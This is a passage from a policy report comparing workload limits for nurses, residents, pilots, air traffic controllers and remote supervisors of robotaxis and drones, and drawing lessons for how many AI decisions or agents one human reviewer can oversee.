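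Queensland's experience supports the same conclusion. Its health service already had a workload planning tool, the Business Planning Framework, before it introduced the ratios. According to Aiken and colleagues, half of the nurses on medical and surgical wards still reported having too few staff to get the work done. If the hospitals without ratios used the same tool, the Lancet study compared hospitals that had both the tool and ratios with hospitals that had only the tool.

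### Handovers, breaks and shortages

Shorter shifts mean doctors hand over patients more often, and each handover is a chance to lose information. In ROSTERS, the number of handovers rose by about 25%, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. The increase was similar at every unit, so it doesn't explain why some units did so much worse than others, but it may have contributed to the overall rise in errors. In FIRST, 46% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over patients with unresolved problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. Residents under the standard rules were also nearly twice as likely to report leaving in the middle of an operation.

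California's nurse ratios create a different problem because they apply at all times. Four nurses with 20 patients are at the limit of five each. When one goes to lunch, the other three have almost seven each, so the hospital needs a fifth nurse to cover. Hospital managers found it difficult to comply during breaks and meals, according to a study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory nurse staffing ratios and hospital quality* (2009).

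Setting a ratio also does not itself produce more nurses, so a hospital that cannot find enough has to close beds, take nurses from elsewhere or break the law. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients, and 32.3% of the hospitals in *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* did not comply. Worries about shortages also contributed to opposition to a federal staffing minimum for US nursing homes. If the Queensland hospitals with ratios had hired nurses away from the others, the Queensland study would have overstated the benefit to the state as a whole.

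Hospitals can also comply by moving work to people whom the limit doesn't cover. The 2011 limit of 16 hours applied only to first-year residents, so a hospital could give their night work to more senior residents, who could still work for 24 hours. In California, Han's team found that nursing assistants' time per patient rose by about a quarter of an hour a day, which suggests that hospitals didn't pay for extra nurses by employing fewer assistants.

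An agency that had to limit its reviewers' caseloads could respond in similar ways, by letting claims wait or by moving experienced staff from appeals to routine review. Neither change would appear in the figures for claims per reviewer.

### Caring for patients and checking a machine

A nurse with fewer patients has more time to give medicines, clean wounds and help people out of bed, and this may account for much of the fall in deaths. People who review AI output do none of these things. However, nurses also watch for early signs that a patient is getting worse, which is much closer to monitoring an automated system. Before Queensland introduced ratios, nearly a third of the nurses whom Aiken and colleagues surveyed thought they had too few staff to detect those signs. Each one-patient reduction in a nurse's workload was associated with 13% lower odds that the nurse reported too little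 time to notice changes. The study cannot separate the benefits of better monitoring from those of better care, so it does not show that a lighter caseload would improve AI review by the same amount.

Reading test results may be the hospital task closest to approving individual decisions. Landrigan's team cites a 1971 study in which residents made more mistakes reading electrocardiograms when they were short of sleep. An office reviewer who has slept normally is far less tired than a resident at the end of a 24-hour shift, so findings about extreme fatigue are a poor guide to whether she should work six hours or seven. Those findings are more relevant to people who monitor AI systems through the night.

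The harm from handovers also depends on the job. A benefits reviewer can finish a four-minute claim before she goes home, and her colleague can start the next claim without knowing anything about the last one. Someone who supervises an AI agent on a week-long task has to tell the next supervisor what the agent has done and what looked suspicious, so short shifts may do more harm there.

The results on staffing committees probably carry over to AI oversight better than the results on deaths, because they concern how employers respond to the law. A hospital that has to pay for more nurses and an agency that has to pay for more reviewers have much the same reason to write a plan that changes nothing.

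A government could also copy Queensland's design. It could limit caseloads at 27 benefits offices, leave 28 others as they are, and have senior officers recheck 400 decisions from each office before the change and 400 after. At ten minutes each, the 44,000 rechecks would take about 7,300 hours, or about a year's work for four officers. If the government chose the 27 offices at random, the results would support a stronger causal claim than the Queensland study can.

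## Can a number and a process duty work together? Flight crews and air traffic controllers

Most hospital staffing laws impose either a ratio or a duty to plan, but US airlines face both a numerical limit and a process duty. The law limits how long a pilot may be on duty, and an airline that wants to exceed the limit must first show the regulator, with data from its own flights, that its pilots will be just as safe. Air traffic control also limits how much work a controller receives at once.

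### The crash near Buffalo

In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had spent the previous night in a crew lounge, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle. In 2010 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write new limits on pilots' hours, based on the best available science. The FAA then issued Part 117 of the aviation regulations, which has applied to passenger airlines since January 2014.

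The crash is a weak argument for a limit on duty hours. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which explains the rule, notes that accident investigators recommended action on fatigue but did not call it a cause of the crash. The pilots had been on duty for less than nine hours, and Part 117 would have allowed them 12. Their problem was probably poor sleep before work, which a duty limit does little to prevent.

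A 2004 crash at Kirksville, Missouri, which killed 13 people, fits the rule better. Investigators concluded that fatigue probably contributed, citing a short night's rest, an early start, several flights and a long day. Under the old rules, airlines could effectively keep pilots on duty for 16 hours at any time of day, and they regularly cut the required nine hours of rest.

### One pilot's roster

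Part 117 limits the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until the plane parks after the last flight. The maximum depends on the start time and the number of flights. These are some of the values, in hours, from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, which covers flights without relief pilots:

| Pilot reports at | 1–2 flights | 4 flights | 5 flights | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
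| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 04:00–04:59 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 | 12 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The maximum duty is shorter at night because people are sleepiest between about 2 and 6 a.m. It is also shorter when crews fly more flights in a day, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding and dangerous parts of the job.

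Suppose a pilot reports at 6:30 on Monday morning for five flights of an hour and a half each. She may be on duty for 11.5 hours, so she must park the plane by 6 p.m. Her 7.5 hours in the air are within the separate limit on flight time, which AeroSafety World (2012) gives as eight or nine hours, depending on when she reports. She must then have ten hours off, including the chance to sleep for eight. If she parks at 6 p.m. and the airline releases her immediately, she can report again at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, but with a start that early and five flights, she may work only nine hours, until 1 p.m. If she reports at 6 a.m. instead, she can work until 5:30 p.m. The table therefore discourages the airline from giving her the shortest legal rest.

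Five days like Monday add up to 57.5 duty hours, just under the limit of 60 in seven days. But the *FTDT Calculator* from ALPA, a pilots' union, also lists limits of 190 duty hours and 100 flight hours in 28 days. At 37.5 flight hours a week, she would reach the 100-hour flight limit during the third week.

The table shows that a numerical limit can vary with conditions and still be easy to check. The table works because schedulers know the start time and number of flights in advance, whereas a benefits agency often learns how hard a claim is only after an employee opens it. A similar table might suit people who monitor AI systems overnight, since their employer also knows when they start.

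Part 117 also binds the pilot. The airline may not assign a duty that is scheduled to exceed the limits in the table, and the pilot may not accept one. Before each flight she must declare that she is fit to fly, and she may not start or continue a duty if she is too tired.

### Earning an exception

An airline can exceed these limits only with a fatigue risk management system. According to eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system*, the FAA must approve the system, which must provide "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the fixed limits. It must include a policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, monitoring, an incident-reporting process and regular evaluation. This system is separate from the simpler fatigue plan that every passenger airline must have.

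FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Aviation Safety* (2013) describes how an airline can apply. Suppose it wants to keep two pilots on duty for 14.5 hours when the table allows 14. It would:

1. explain why it needs the extra half-hour, and predict how tired the pilots will be;
2. design a study and decide in advance what result would count as safe;
3. get the FAA's permission to operate test flights, under a temporary exemption if necessary;
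4. measure the sleep, alertness and performance of volunteer pilots, for example with wrist monitors and reaction-time tests;
5. submit the data and its proposed procedures, which the FAA can accept or reject.

The airline compares the test flights with similar flights inside the limits, according to slides in the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements*. Suppose 20 of 100 pilots are very sleepy at the end of a flight inside the limits and 24 of 100 at the end of a longer test flight. The difference could easily be chance, but the data are also consistent with a true increase of 15 percentage points. An airline that tests few pilots can therefore find "no significant difference" on a schedule that is considerably worse. Under the guidance, the airline proposes and justifies its own safety standard, so a lot depends on how critically the FAA reads the application.

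A headquarters office makes that decision, and the airline's usual inspector only issues the paperwork. The sample authorisation in the FAA's *OpSpec A318, Approval of a Fatigue Risk Management System (FRMS)* (2016) covers only the operation the airline tested. The airline must send the FAA its fatigue data every quarter for two years, every six months in the third year and annually after that. If it exceeds its new limits, it must tell the FAA immediately. The FAA also audits the operation at least quarterly for the first two years.

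The FAA decides how long an approval lasts. The sample has no withdrawal clause, but the FAA has a general power to amend an airline's operating specifications when safety requires it, and can do so immediately in an emergency. When an approval ends, the ordinary limits apply again.

An airline has a much better incentive to measure carefully than a cytology laboratory did. The airline gains a longer duty day if its measurements are good enough, but the laboratory gained nothing, because a supervisor's checks could only lower a screener's limit below 100 slides. A benefits agency might respond to a similar incentive, such as a legal maximum of 60 claims a day that it could raise to 90 after showing that reviewers still catch errors.

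The same incentive gives the airline a reason to produce flattering data. The FAA's guidance says that by the fourth month of a new operation, fatigue reports should be few and stable, or clearly falling. Reports also fall when pilots are afraid to make them. To reduce that risk, the guidance tells airlines not to punish pilots who report fatigue and to have people outside the fatigue team check that team's work.

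### The EU's version

The EU's limits also vary with the start time and number of flights. The ordinary maximum is 13 hours, which airlines can extend in some circumstances. *Effectiveness of the Current Flight and Duty Time Limitations* (Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen, 2025) describes a minimum rest of 12 hours or the length of the previous duty, whichever is longer. The pilot in the example would get 12 hours off after her Monday duty instead of ten.

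The more important difference is that the EU requires some fatigue management even when an airline stays within the limits. This requirement used to apply only to night duties longer than ten hours. The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2023/023/R* (2023) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, added the recommendations of a study of night and late-finishing duties to the rules, and the requirement now applies to all such duties. A European airline that complies with the table may therefore still have to manage fatigue on a particular route, while a US airline needs a full approved fatigue management system only if it wants to exceed the table.

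### Sleepy within the limits

When the EU adopted its current rules in 2014, it told EASA to keep checking whether they worked. *Merge of the Results of the Current and Previous Contract* (Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues, 2025) combines two studies of pilots and cabin crew on ordinary flights. TravelDailyNews reports that the first covered 24 airlines. Crew members kept sleep logs and rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 as the plane began its last descent of the duty. The researchers counted 7 or more as high fatigue. In a driving experiment they cite, almost half of the drivers had a significantly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes of rating themselves at 7.

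| Type of duty | Ratings that showed high fatigue |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 16% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night | 32% |
| Night, over 10 hours | 42% |
| Over 13 hours, starting between 06:00 and 13:29 | 40% |

The rules therefore permit duties that leave about two in five crew members sleepy just before landing. The figure was close to 70% for overnight duties of more than 11 hours when crews had crossed time zones and their body clocks were in an unknown state. The researchers had few observations of such duties, however.

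These studies are good evidence that fatigue rises with the length of the duty and the number of flights, so it makes sense for the limits to depend on both. They provide little evidence of how much the limits help, because every airline studied operated under them. They also measured sleepiness but didn't show whether sleepier crews made more errors.

The reaction-time tests are particularly worrying because their results hardly differed between types of duty, even though the sleepiness ratings did. Sallinen and colleagues conclude that the tests aren't sensitive enough for unsupervised use on real flights. If a US airline relied mainly on such a test to prove that a longer schedule was equally safe, almost any schedule could pass.

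Roelen and colleagues call the structure of the limits sound but argue that tighter limits "could be ineffective", because many factors interact, and that airlines should tailor their measures to each operation. This is only partly convincing, because their own data show more fatigue on longer duties, so shorter ones would probably help. But they also found that sleep in the previous 24 hours strongly predicted fatigue, and a cap on duty hours doesn't ensure that crew sleep. For instance, crew on call at home must not have been awake for more than 18 hours by the end of a flight, but the researchers think this rule may fail for people who slept badly beforehand.

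Naps are an example of what tailoring can add. On duties of more than 13 hours, pilots were less fatigued when they finished after 2 a.m. than when they finished before 11 p.m. Planned cockpit naps may explain the difference, since pilots took them on 43% of the later duties and 23% of the earlier ones, but the late group was small. *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*, by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that led the research, says the team recommended extending fatigue management to all duties of ten hours or more.

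There is less evidence that fatigue management systems themselves work. Nobody appears to have compared errors at airlines that have an approved system with errors at similar airlines that only follow the limits. Transport unions worry that some systems are merely "compliant on paper", according to ETF's *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns*. Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns* describes a 2026 EASA report in which traditional network airlines had higher levels of fatigue reporting. Such reports can't settle whether the systems work, because those airlines' crews may be more tired or just more willing to report it.

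### Why cargo pilots are exempt

The FAA first proposed the same limits for cargo pilots, on the grounds that the causes of fatigue are universal. The final rule left them out because of the cost, and cargo airlines may choose whether to follow it. Its estimates changed considerably during the dispute that followed:

| Date of estimate | Cost of including cargo | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | $306 million | $20–33 million for each fatal crash avoided |
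| December 2012 | $550 million | Up to $31 million |
| December 2014 | $452 million | $3–10 million |

On the first set of figures, the limits would have had to prevent between nine and fifteen fatal cargo crashes for their benefits to match their costs. The passenger rule was close to break-even. Its costs were $390 million, and the FAA put its benefits at $376 million in its main estimate and $716 million in its high one. The FAA argued that benefits it had not quantified made up the difference.

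Pilots' unions replied that Congress had listed the factors the FAA should consider, such as time of day and sleep research, and that cost was not among them. Cargo airlines pointed out that the list ended with any other matter the FAA considered appropriate. They also said their pilots flew fewer hours and could often sleep in good rest facilities while workers sorted the cargo. The FAA sided with the airlines on cost in its *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014). The D.C. Circuit held in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016) that considering cost was reasonable, and it rejected the union's challenge.

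During the dispute, in August 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. Investigators listed the first officer's fatigue among the contributing factors. This one crash doesn't show that the FAA's arithmetic was wrong, because including cargo would have cost far more than the value the agency put on avoiding a crash.

Cargo pilots get just as tired as passenger pilots, but they are exempt because fewer people die if a cargo plane crashes. A regulator that applied the same test to AI review would probably limit caseloads where a single error can kill someone, and might exempt an agency whose errors each cost a claimant a few hundred dollars. That could be a mistake if the agency makes thousands of these errors, so the regulator should consider the number of errors as well as the harm from each.

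### When a sector is full

Limits on hours do not control how hard each hour is. An air traffic controller is usually responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, which may contain three aircraft or fifteen.

In the United States, each sector has an alert value, the number of aircraft at which software warns traffic managers that the controller may have too much to do. The FAA's baseline depends on how long aircraft normally stay in the sector. It is roughly

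alert value = 5/3 × average minutes in the sector, up to a maximum of 18

If aircraft take six minutes to cross, the baseline is 10 aircraft, and if they take nine, it is 15. In a steady flow, a new aircraft enters every 36 seconds in either case. Facilities can adjust the value for local conditions. Managers use the value as a prompt for judgement, so they can accept more aircraft if the traffic is simple, or act before traffic reaches it if there are storms.

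Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, estimates the capacity of an airspace sector with a workload simulation. The simulation assigns a time to each of the controller's tasks, such as answering a pilot's first call or separating two aircraft on conflicting paths. It then runs realistic traffic through the sector and adds up the controller's working time. The sector is full when these tasks take 42 minutes of an hour, or 70%. The other 18 minutes leave room for thinking, recovery and anything the model omits.

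An invented example shows why a simulation helps. Suppose each aircraft needs 45 seconds of routine work, and each pair of aircraft has a 2% chance of a conflict that takes a minute to resolve. With 20 aircraft an hour, the controller has about 19 minutes of work. With 40, she has about 46 minutes, more than twice as much, because the number of pairs more than quadruples. The sector is full at 37 aircraft. Benefits claims don't conflict with each other, so their total review time grows roughly in line with their number. For AI agents that interact, oversight time may grow faster than the number of agents, as it does with aircraft.

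When the forecast exceeds what a sector can handle, managers first look for spare capacity, for example by splitting the sector between two controllers. If that isn't enough, they send some flights around the sector, space them further apart or delay their departure. In Europe, a central unit at Eurocontrol assigns later take-off times, so the extra planes wait at the airport. In both systems, managers protect controllers by holding back traffic rather than expecting them to handle each aircraft faster.

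Restricting the flow of work may be the most useful idea in aviation for AI oversight. Air traffic managers do this routinely, and Naito has proposed it for work going into review, though the proposal is untested. Pausing a benefits agency's AI system would be cheaper than delaying aircraft, although claimants would still wait longer. Pausing would work only where an employee must approve each decision before it takes effect.

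### Controllers' hours and the shortage of staff

Controllers also have duty limits. US tower controllers may not normally work more than ten hours in a row, and they must have 24 hours off in every seven days. The EU imposes a process duty on each air traffic control provider. The provider must set limits that include a maximum shift length, a maximum time without a break and a minimum rest period, but the law leaves the figures to the provider. It must also consult its controllers about the roster.

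The US limits still allow six ten-hour days a week, and controllers at short-staffed facilities have worked that schedule. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that the number of controllers fell about 13% between 2010 and 2024, and that overtime costs had more than tripled since 2013. It also found that the FAA had too many controllers at some facilities and too few at others, so hiring alone would not solve the problem.

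In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and the airport's arriving and departing planes, which are often separate jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board, which concluded its investigation in January 2026, mainly emphasized the helicopter route and the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also listed the high workload of the combined job among the causes. A supervisor had decided when to combine the jobs, so the controller depended on the supervisor's judgement of how much work was too much.

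Later in 2025 the FAA reduced air traffic across the country when it was short of controllers. During the government shutdown that autumn, controllers worked without pay and many stayed at home. In November the FAA cited the strain on controllers and ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, starting at 4%. The cuts reached 6% before the agency reversed them. They disrupted passengers and airlines, who could see that the shortage of controllers was the reason. An office that is short of AI reviewers can shorten its reviews without anyone outside noticing.

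### What AI deployers lack

Aviation can combine numerical limits with monitored exceptions partly because one safety regulator sets the limits and judges the exceptions. The FAA employs specialists, can compare airlines and can stop an unsafe operation. Most AI deployers have no equivalent regulator. Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the state's AI law, but the law doesn't require that office to approve workload studies. Health insurers and hospitals do have specialist regulators, but they would need new expertise to judge how well people review AI output.

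Airlines also learn from small failures. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes and fatigue with some protection from punishment, and EU law requires organisations to analyse the reports and follow them up. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but a reviewer who realises she has approved fifty claims without reading them probably hasn't caused a serious incident. She may also expect to be disciplined if she admits it. Without reports of small failures, a regulator that allowed an agency to exceed a caseload limit would have to rely heavily on seeded errors and rechecked decisions.

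Pilots and controllers also hold licences. The training behind a licence makes it easier to apply one limit to many employers, and a pilot who accepts an illegal duty breaks the law herself. A benefits reviewer usually has no licence and no legal right to refuse to take another claim because she has already had too many. A licence is not enough by itself. Cigna's doctors had licences, but no rule like Part 117's set a limit for both them and their employer.

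## How many automated machines may one person supervise?

When machines drive or fly themselves, one person may be the only human watching several of them, and a few laws limit how many. China allows at most three driverless taxis per remote safety officer, and the United States normally allows one small drone per pilot. Some companies want each person to supervise more machines, because theirs need help much less often than these ratios suggest.

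### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use a simple formula for the number of machines one person can supervise, known as fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in the early 2000s:

supervisable machines = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a warehouse robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 such robots. While one robot works alone, the supervisor has time to help the other five.

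Dividing one by the share of time a machine needs help gives the same answer. The robot needs help for two minutes in every 12, or a sixth of the time, so six robots keep the supervisor fully occupied. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, which has since closed its service, disclosed that people assisted its cars 2% to 4% of the time. The formula gives 25 to 50 cars per assistant. Cruise said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so its assistants were busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

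Cruise needed that slack because the formula assumes that machines take turns. It gives six robots only if each one asks for help just as the supervisor finishes with the last. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives these results:

| Robots per supervisor | Average wait for help | Share of time that two or more need help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 seconds | 15% |
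| 4 | 78 seconds | 28% |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 43% |
| 6 | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 58% |

The harm from a three-minute wait depends on what the machine does in the meantime. A warehouse robot that stops in an aisle gets slightly less done, but a drone with a low battery may crash.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the formula, so that each intervention takes up the helping time plus the time the machine waits. If the robots wait three minutes on average, the limit falls from six to three (10 ÷ 5 + 1). In their drone simulation, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them, so a faster way to give commands would have helped only a little.

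### When every machine asks at once

The queueing model still assumes that robots run into trouble independently of one another. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. The company later acknowledged that the blackout caused a spike in requests, and that some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

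If a blackout makes 1,000 cars send questions at once, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants need about seven minutes to answer them all. On an ordinary day they might have plenty of spare time. A ratio strict enough for a blackout would leave most assistants idle for the rest of the year, so an operator also needs reserve staff and machines that can wait safely.

An emergency with one vehicle can also leave the others unwatched. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, cites an unresolved question from earlier research about how many extra operators a company needs when one operator takes over a vehicle. If that operator was watching N vehicles, the company could need as many as N − 1 extra operators. A law that allows one supervisor per five vehicles should therefore specify what happens to the other four while the supervisor is busy with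 the fifth.

### Watching three to nine cars in Coventry

Researchers at Coventry University tested monitoring separately from intervening. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars in a suburban area modelled on Coventry. They had to spot any car that might need help and pass it to a separate remote operator. The researchers measured performance, workload, decisions and situation awareness (how well participants understood what was going on).

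Moran (2025) reports in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* that participants' awareness was highest with five cars, and that they monitored best with five to seven. Participants who watched only three tended to micromanage, often handing over cars that didn't need help. They took 13 seconds on average to respond.

According to the paper's abstract, participants could temporarily manage a surge to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Moran reports that performance dropped considerably. Both could be describing the same data, because a noticeable drop among 24 people may not be statistically significant. Nine is therefore a doubtful limit, even for short periods.

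A figure of five to seven cars per person is better supported, but only for monitoring. The participants never had to intervene themselves. They were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, and trained staff might manage more. A company with 100 cars and five per monitor would need 20 monitors on duty, plus the people who intervene. Earlier estimates ranged from two vehicles to 12, and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mixed monitoring with intervening.

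The results with three cars suggest that a stricter ratio is not always safer. If supervisors with too little to do interrupt cars that are driving well, a limit of three could make the service worse. But an unnecessary handover usually does less harm than a missed hazard, so a regulator might reasonably accept some micromanagement. Better displays may also reduce it. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave monitors a timer for each stationary car and an alert after ten seconds.

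The type of machine matters too. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored aerial vehicles reported less awareness and more workload than people who monitored ground vehicles. Vibrating alerts improved awareness without adding to workload. These were questionnaire ratings, not counts of missed hazards, but they are a reason not to apply a ratio set for cars to drones.

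### China's limit of three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set a ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles of "no less than 1:3", so each officer may supervise at most three vehicles. The ratio applies only to fully autonomous taxis in designated areas, and the city government must first approve remote supervision. Less automated taxis and all buses must have a safety officer or driver on board. A remote officer must be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency.

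The guidelines are still a trial version. The ministry adopted them in November 2023, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists no later change. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated them, had found no final version by October 2025. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes a separate proposal for mandatory national safety standards for the driving systems. Public comments on the proposal closed in April 2026.

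The ratio is expensive to staff. If taxis run all day and officers work eight-hour shifts, every three taxis need three officers, one for each shift, not counting cover for days off. Sidley cites an estimate that China will have 500,000 robotaxis by 2030. The guidelines would require about 167,000 officers on duty whenever all those taxis were in use.

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for about 30 vehicles per remote assistant. That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' limit of three vehicles per safety officer, unless its assistants don't count as "safety officers" or cities apply the ratio loosely. *What is worse than a back seat driver*, another Coventry paper, warns that some proposed commercial models assign more than 30 vehicles to each operator, although remote staff face communication delays and divided attention that a driver in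 the car does not.

China combines its limit of three with a process duty. Before starting, an operator must write a safety plan that covers staffing, risks and emergency measures, have professionals review it, and submit it to local authorities, who may set stricter requirements than the national guidelines. The ministry doesn't explain in the guidelines how it arrived at three or how an operator with good evidence could qualify for a higher limit.

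### European countries without a national ratio

European laws rely more on approving each service. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and responding to problems when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. It sets no ratio itself and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. The British Standards Institution has published a guide to the human factors of remote operation, BSI Flex 1887. Future Transport News' *Coventry University develops new standards for autonomous vehicles* reports that Coventry researchers were its technical authors.

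Since March 2025 Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on officially approved routes, with a person in a control centre monitoring them. France approves an automated transport system as a whole, including its route and its arrangements for remote intervention, after the organisers demonstrate that it is safe and an independent body assesses the demonstration. Neither country appears to set a single ratio of vehicles to supervisors for every service. This makes sense if a shuttle on a fixed loop needs less attention than a taxi in a city centre, but outsiders then can't easily tell how many vehicles each person supervises.

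### Advising a robotaxi and driving it

Most US robotaxi companies use remote staff to advise their cars, not to drive them. The staff answer questions from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, and the car decides how to use the answer. A remote driver who loses concentration can cause a crash within seconds, whereas a car waiting for advice can usually stop. A ratio of cars to staff that is safe for advice could therefore be very dangerous for remote driving.

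In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Numbers disclosed | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | About 70 on duty, over 3,000 vehicles | Typically nine hours |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None | 7.5 hours of active work |
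| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | None | 12 hours, with breaks |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices | "Relatively small number" | 10-minute break per 75 minutes |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths | None | Not stated |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | Not stated |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, give guidance on request | None | Regular breaks |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures of about 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, though the real ratio is lower when some cars are parked. Under China's limit of three vehicles per person, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty to cover its whole fleet.

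Waymo's figure of 43 and Coventry's five to seven are compatible because the jobs are different. The Coventry participants watched every car continuously and had to notice problems themselves. Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars. Each takes the next request from a shared pool and usually deals with it in seconds. Waymo says its cars resolve most questions themselves before an agent answers.

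The fan-out formula could test whether 43 is reasonable. If a request took an agent 30 seconds, each car would have to go at least 21 minutes between requests. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures, because Waymo calls its request rate and operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential, even though it has published numbers that give a rough ratio. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

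Any ratio based on the current request rate could soon be out of date. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since fallen to about 6% as its cars got better at avoiding them. Waymo expects its requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing to match. A legal limit of 43 vehicles per agent set today might require far too many agents in two years, or be too lenient if Waymo expanded into a city where its cars needed help more often.

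A remote agent's advice can also cause harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies all say their cars reject unsafe suggestions, but this car did not. Nothing in the office's account suggests that the agent was overworked, so a stricter ratio might not have prevented the mistake.

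Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that reported letting its staff drive a car remotely. It says they may do so only in rare cases, after other options fail, and may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The car then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but had never used it outside training. Someone driving even one car at 10 mph should not be answering requests from other cars, so a sensible law would count her as unavailable until she finished.

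Shift lengths also vary. Aurora's specialists work for up to 12 hours, while May Mobility's take a break after every 75 minutes. Longer shifts are easier to defend for people who respond to occasional requests than for people who watch continuously, because of the vigilance decrement. Both companies remove or excuse staff who report fatigue.

Zoox manages workload more directly by tracking how busy its staff are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more people, transfers sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Air traffic managers hold back planes for the same reason. This is Zoox's own policy, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance at any of the companies. Some states have rules on related matters. Zoox cites Californian training requirements, and a letter from Markey's office notes that only Florida requires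 remote operators to be in the United States. No state appears to limit the number of vehicles per remote assistant.

### One drone per pilot

The US drone rule is stricter and clearer. Section 107.35 of the aviation regulations, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, prohibits anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one small drone at a time. The rule makes sense for a pilot who steers by hand and must keep the drone in sight, but less sense for one who mainly watches for problems while the drone flies a programmed route.

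Companies can ask the FAA for an exception. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists section 107.35 among the rules it can waive, and applicants must explain how they will fly safely without it. Waivers have their own conditions. Under one granted in 2025, the FAA can cancel the waiver at any time, and any breach of the conditions is grounds for cancellation.

Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* describes a waiver that allows Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, to have one pilot operate up to six at once. The company says this supports at least 18 installed drones per pilot, because each can fly for up to eight hours a day. The arithmetic works only if six drones are in the air around the clock (6 × 24 ÷ 8 = 18), so "per pilot" must mean a post that several people fill in shifts. Customers also can't all need a drone at the same time,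 yet a storm that sets off alarms across a city could bring requests for all 18 at once. A limit on the number in the air is therefore safer than a limit on the number installed.

The FAA wants to replace case-by-case waivers for many drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposed a new set of "performance-based" rules, Part 108. Lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Operations with higher risk because of the drones' size, weight or speed, or the size of the fleet, would need a certificate. To get one, an operator would have to pass a thorough review and develop a safety management system and a training programme.

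Certified operators would also need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* explains that the draft would let a single supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some situations, although some experts find the draft's treatment of supervision inconsistent. A company with a large fleet would then probably have to justify its staffing as part of its safety system, instead of asking for a waiver from a limit of one drone per person.

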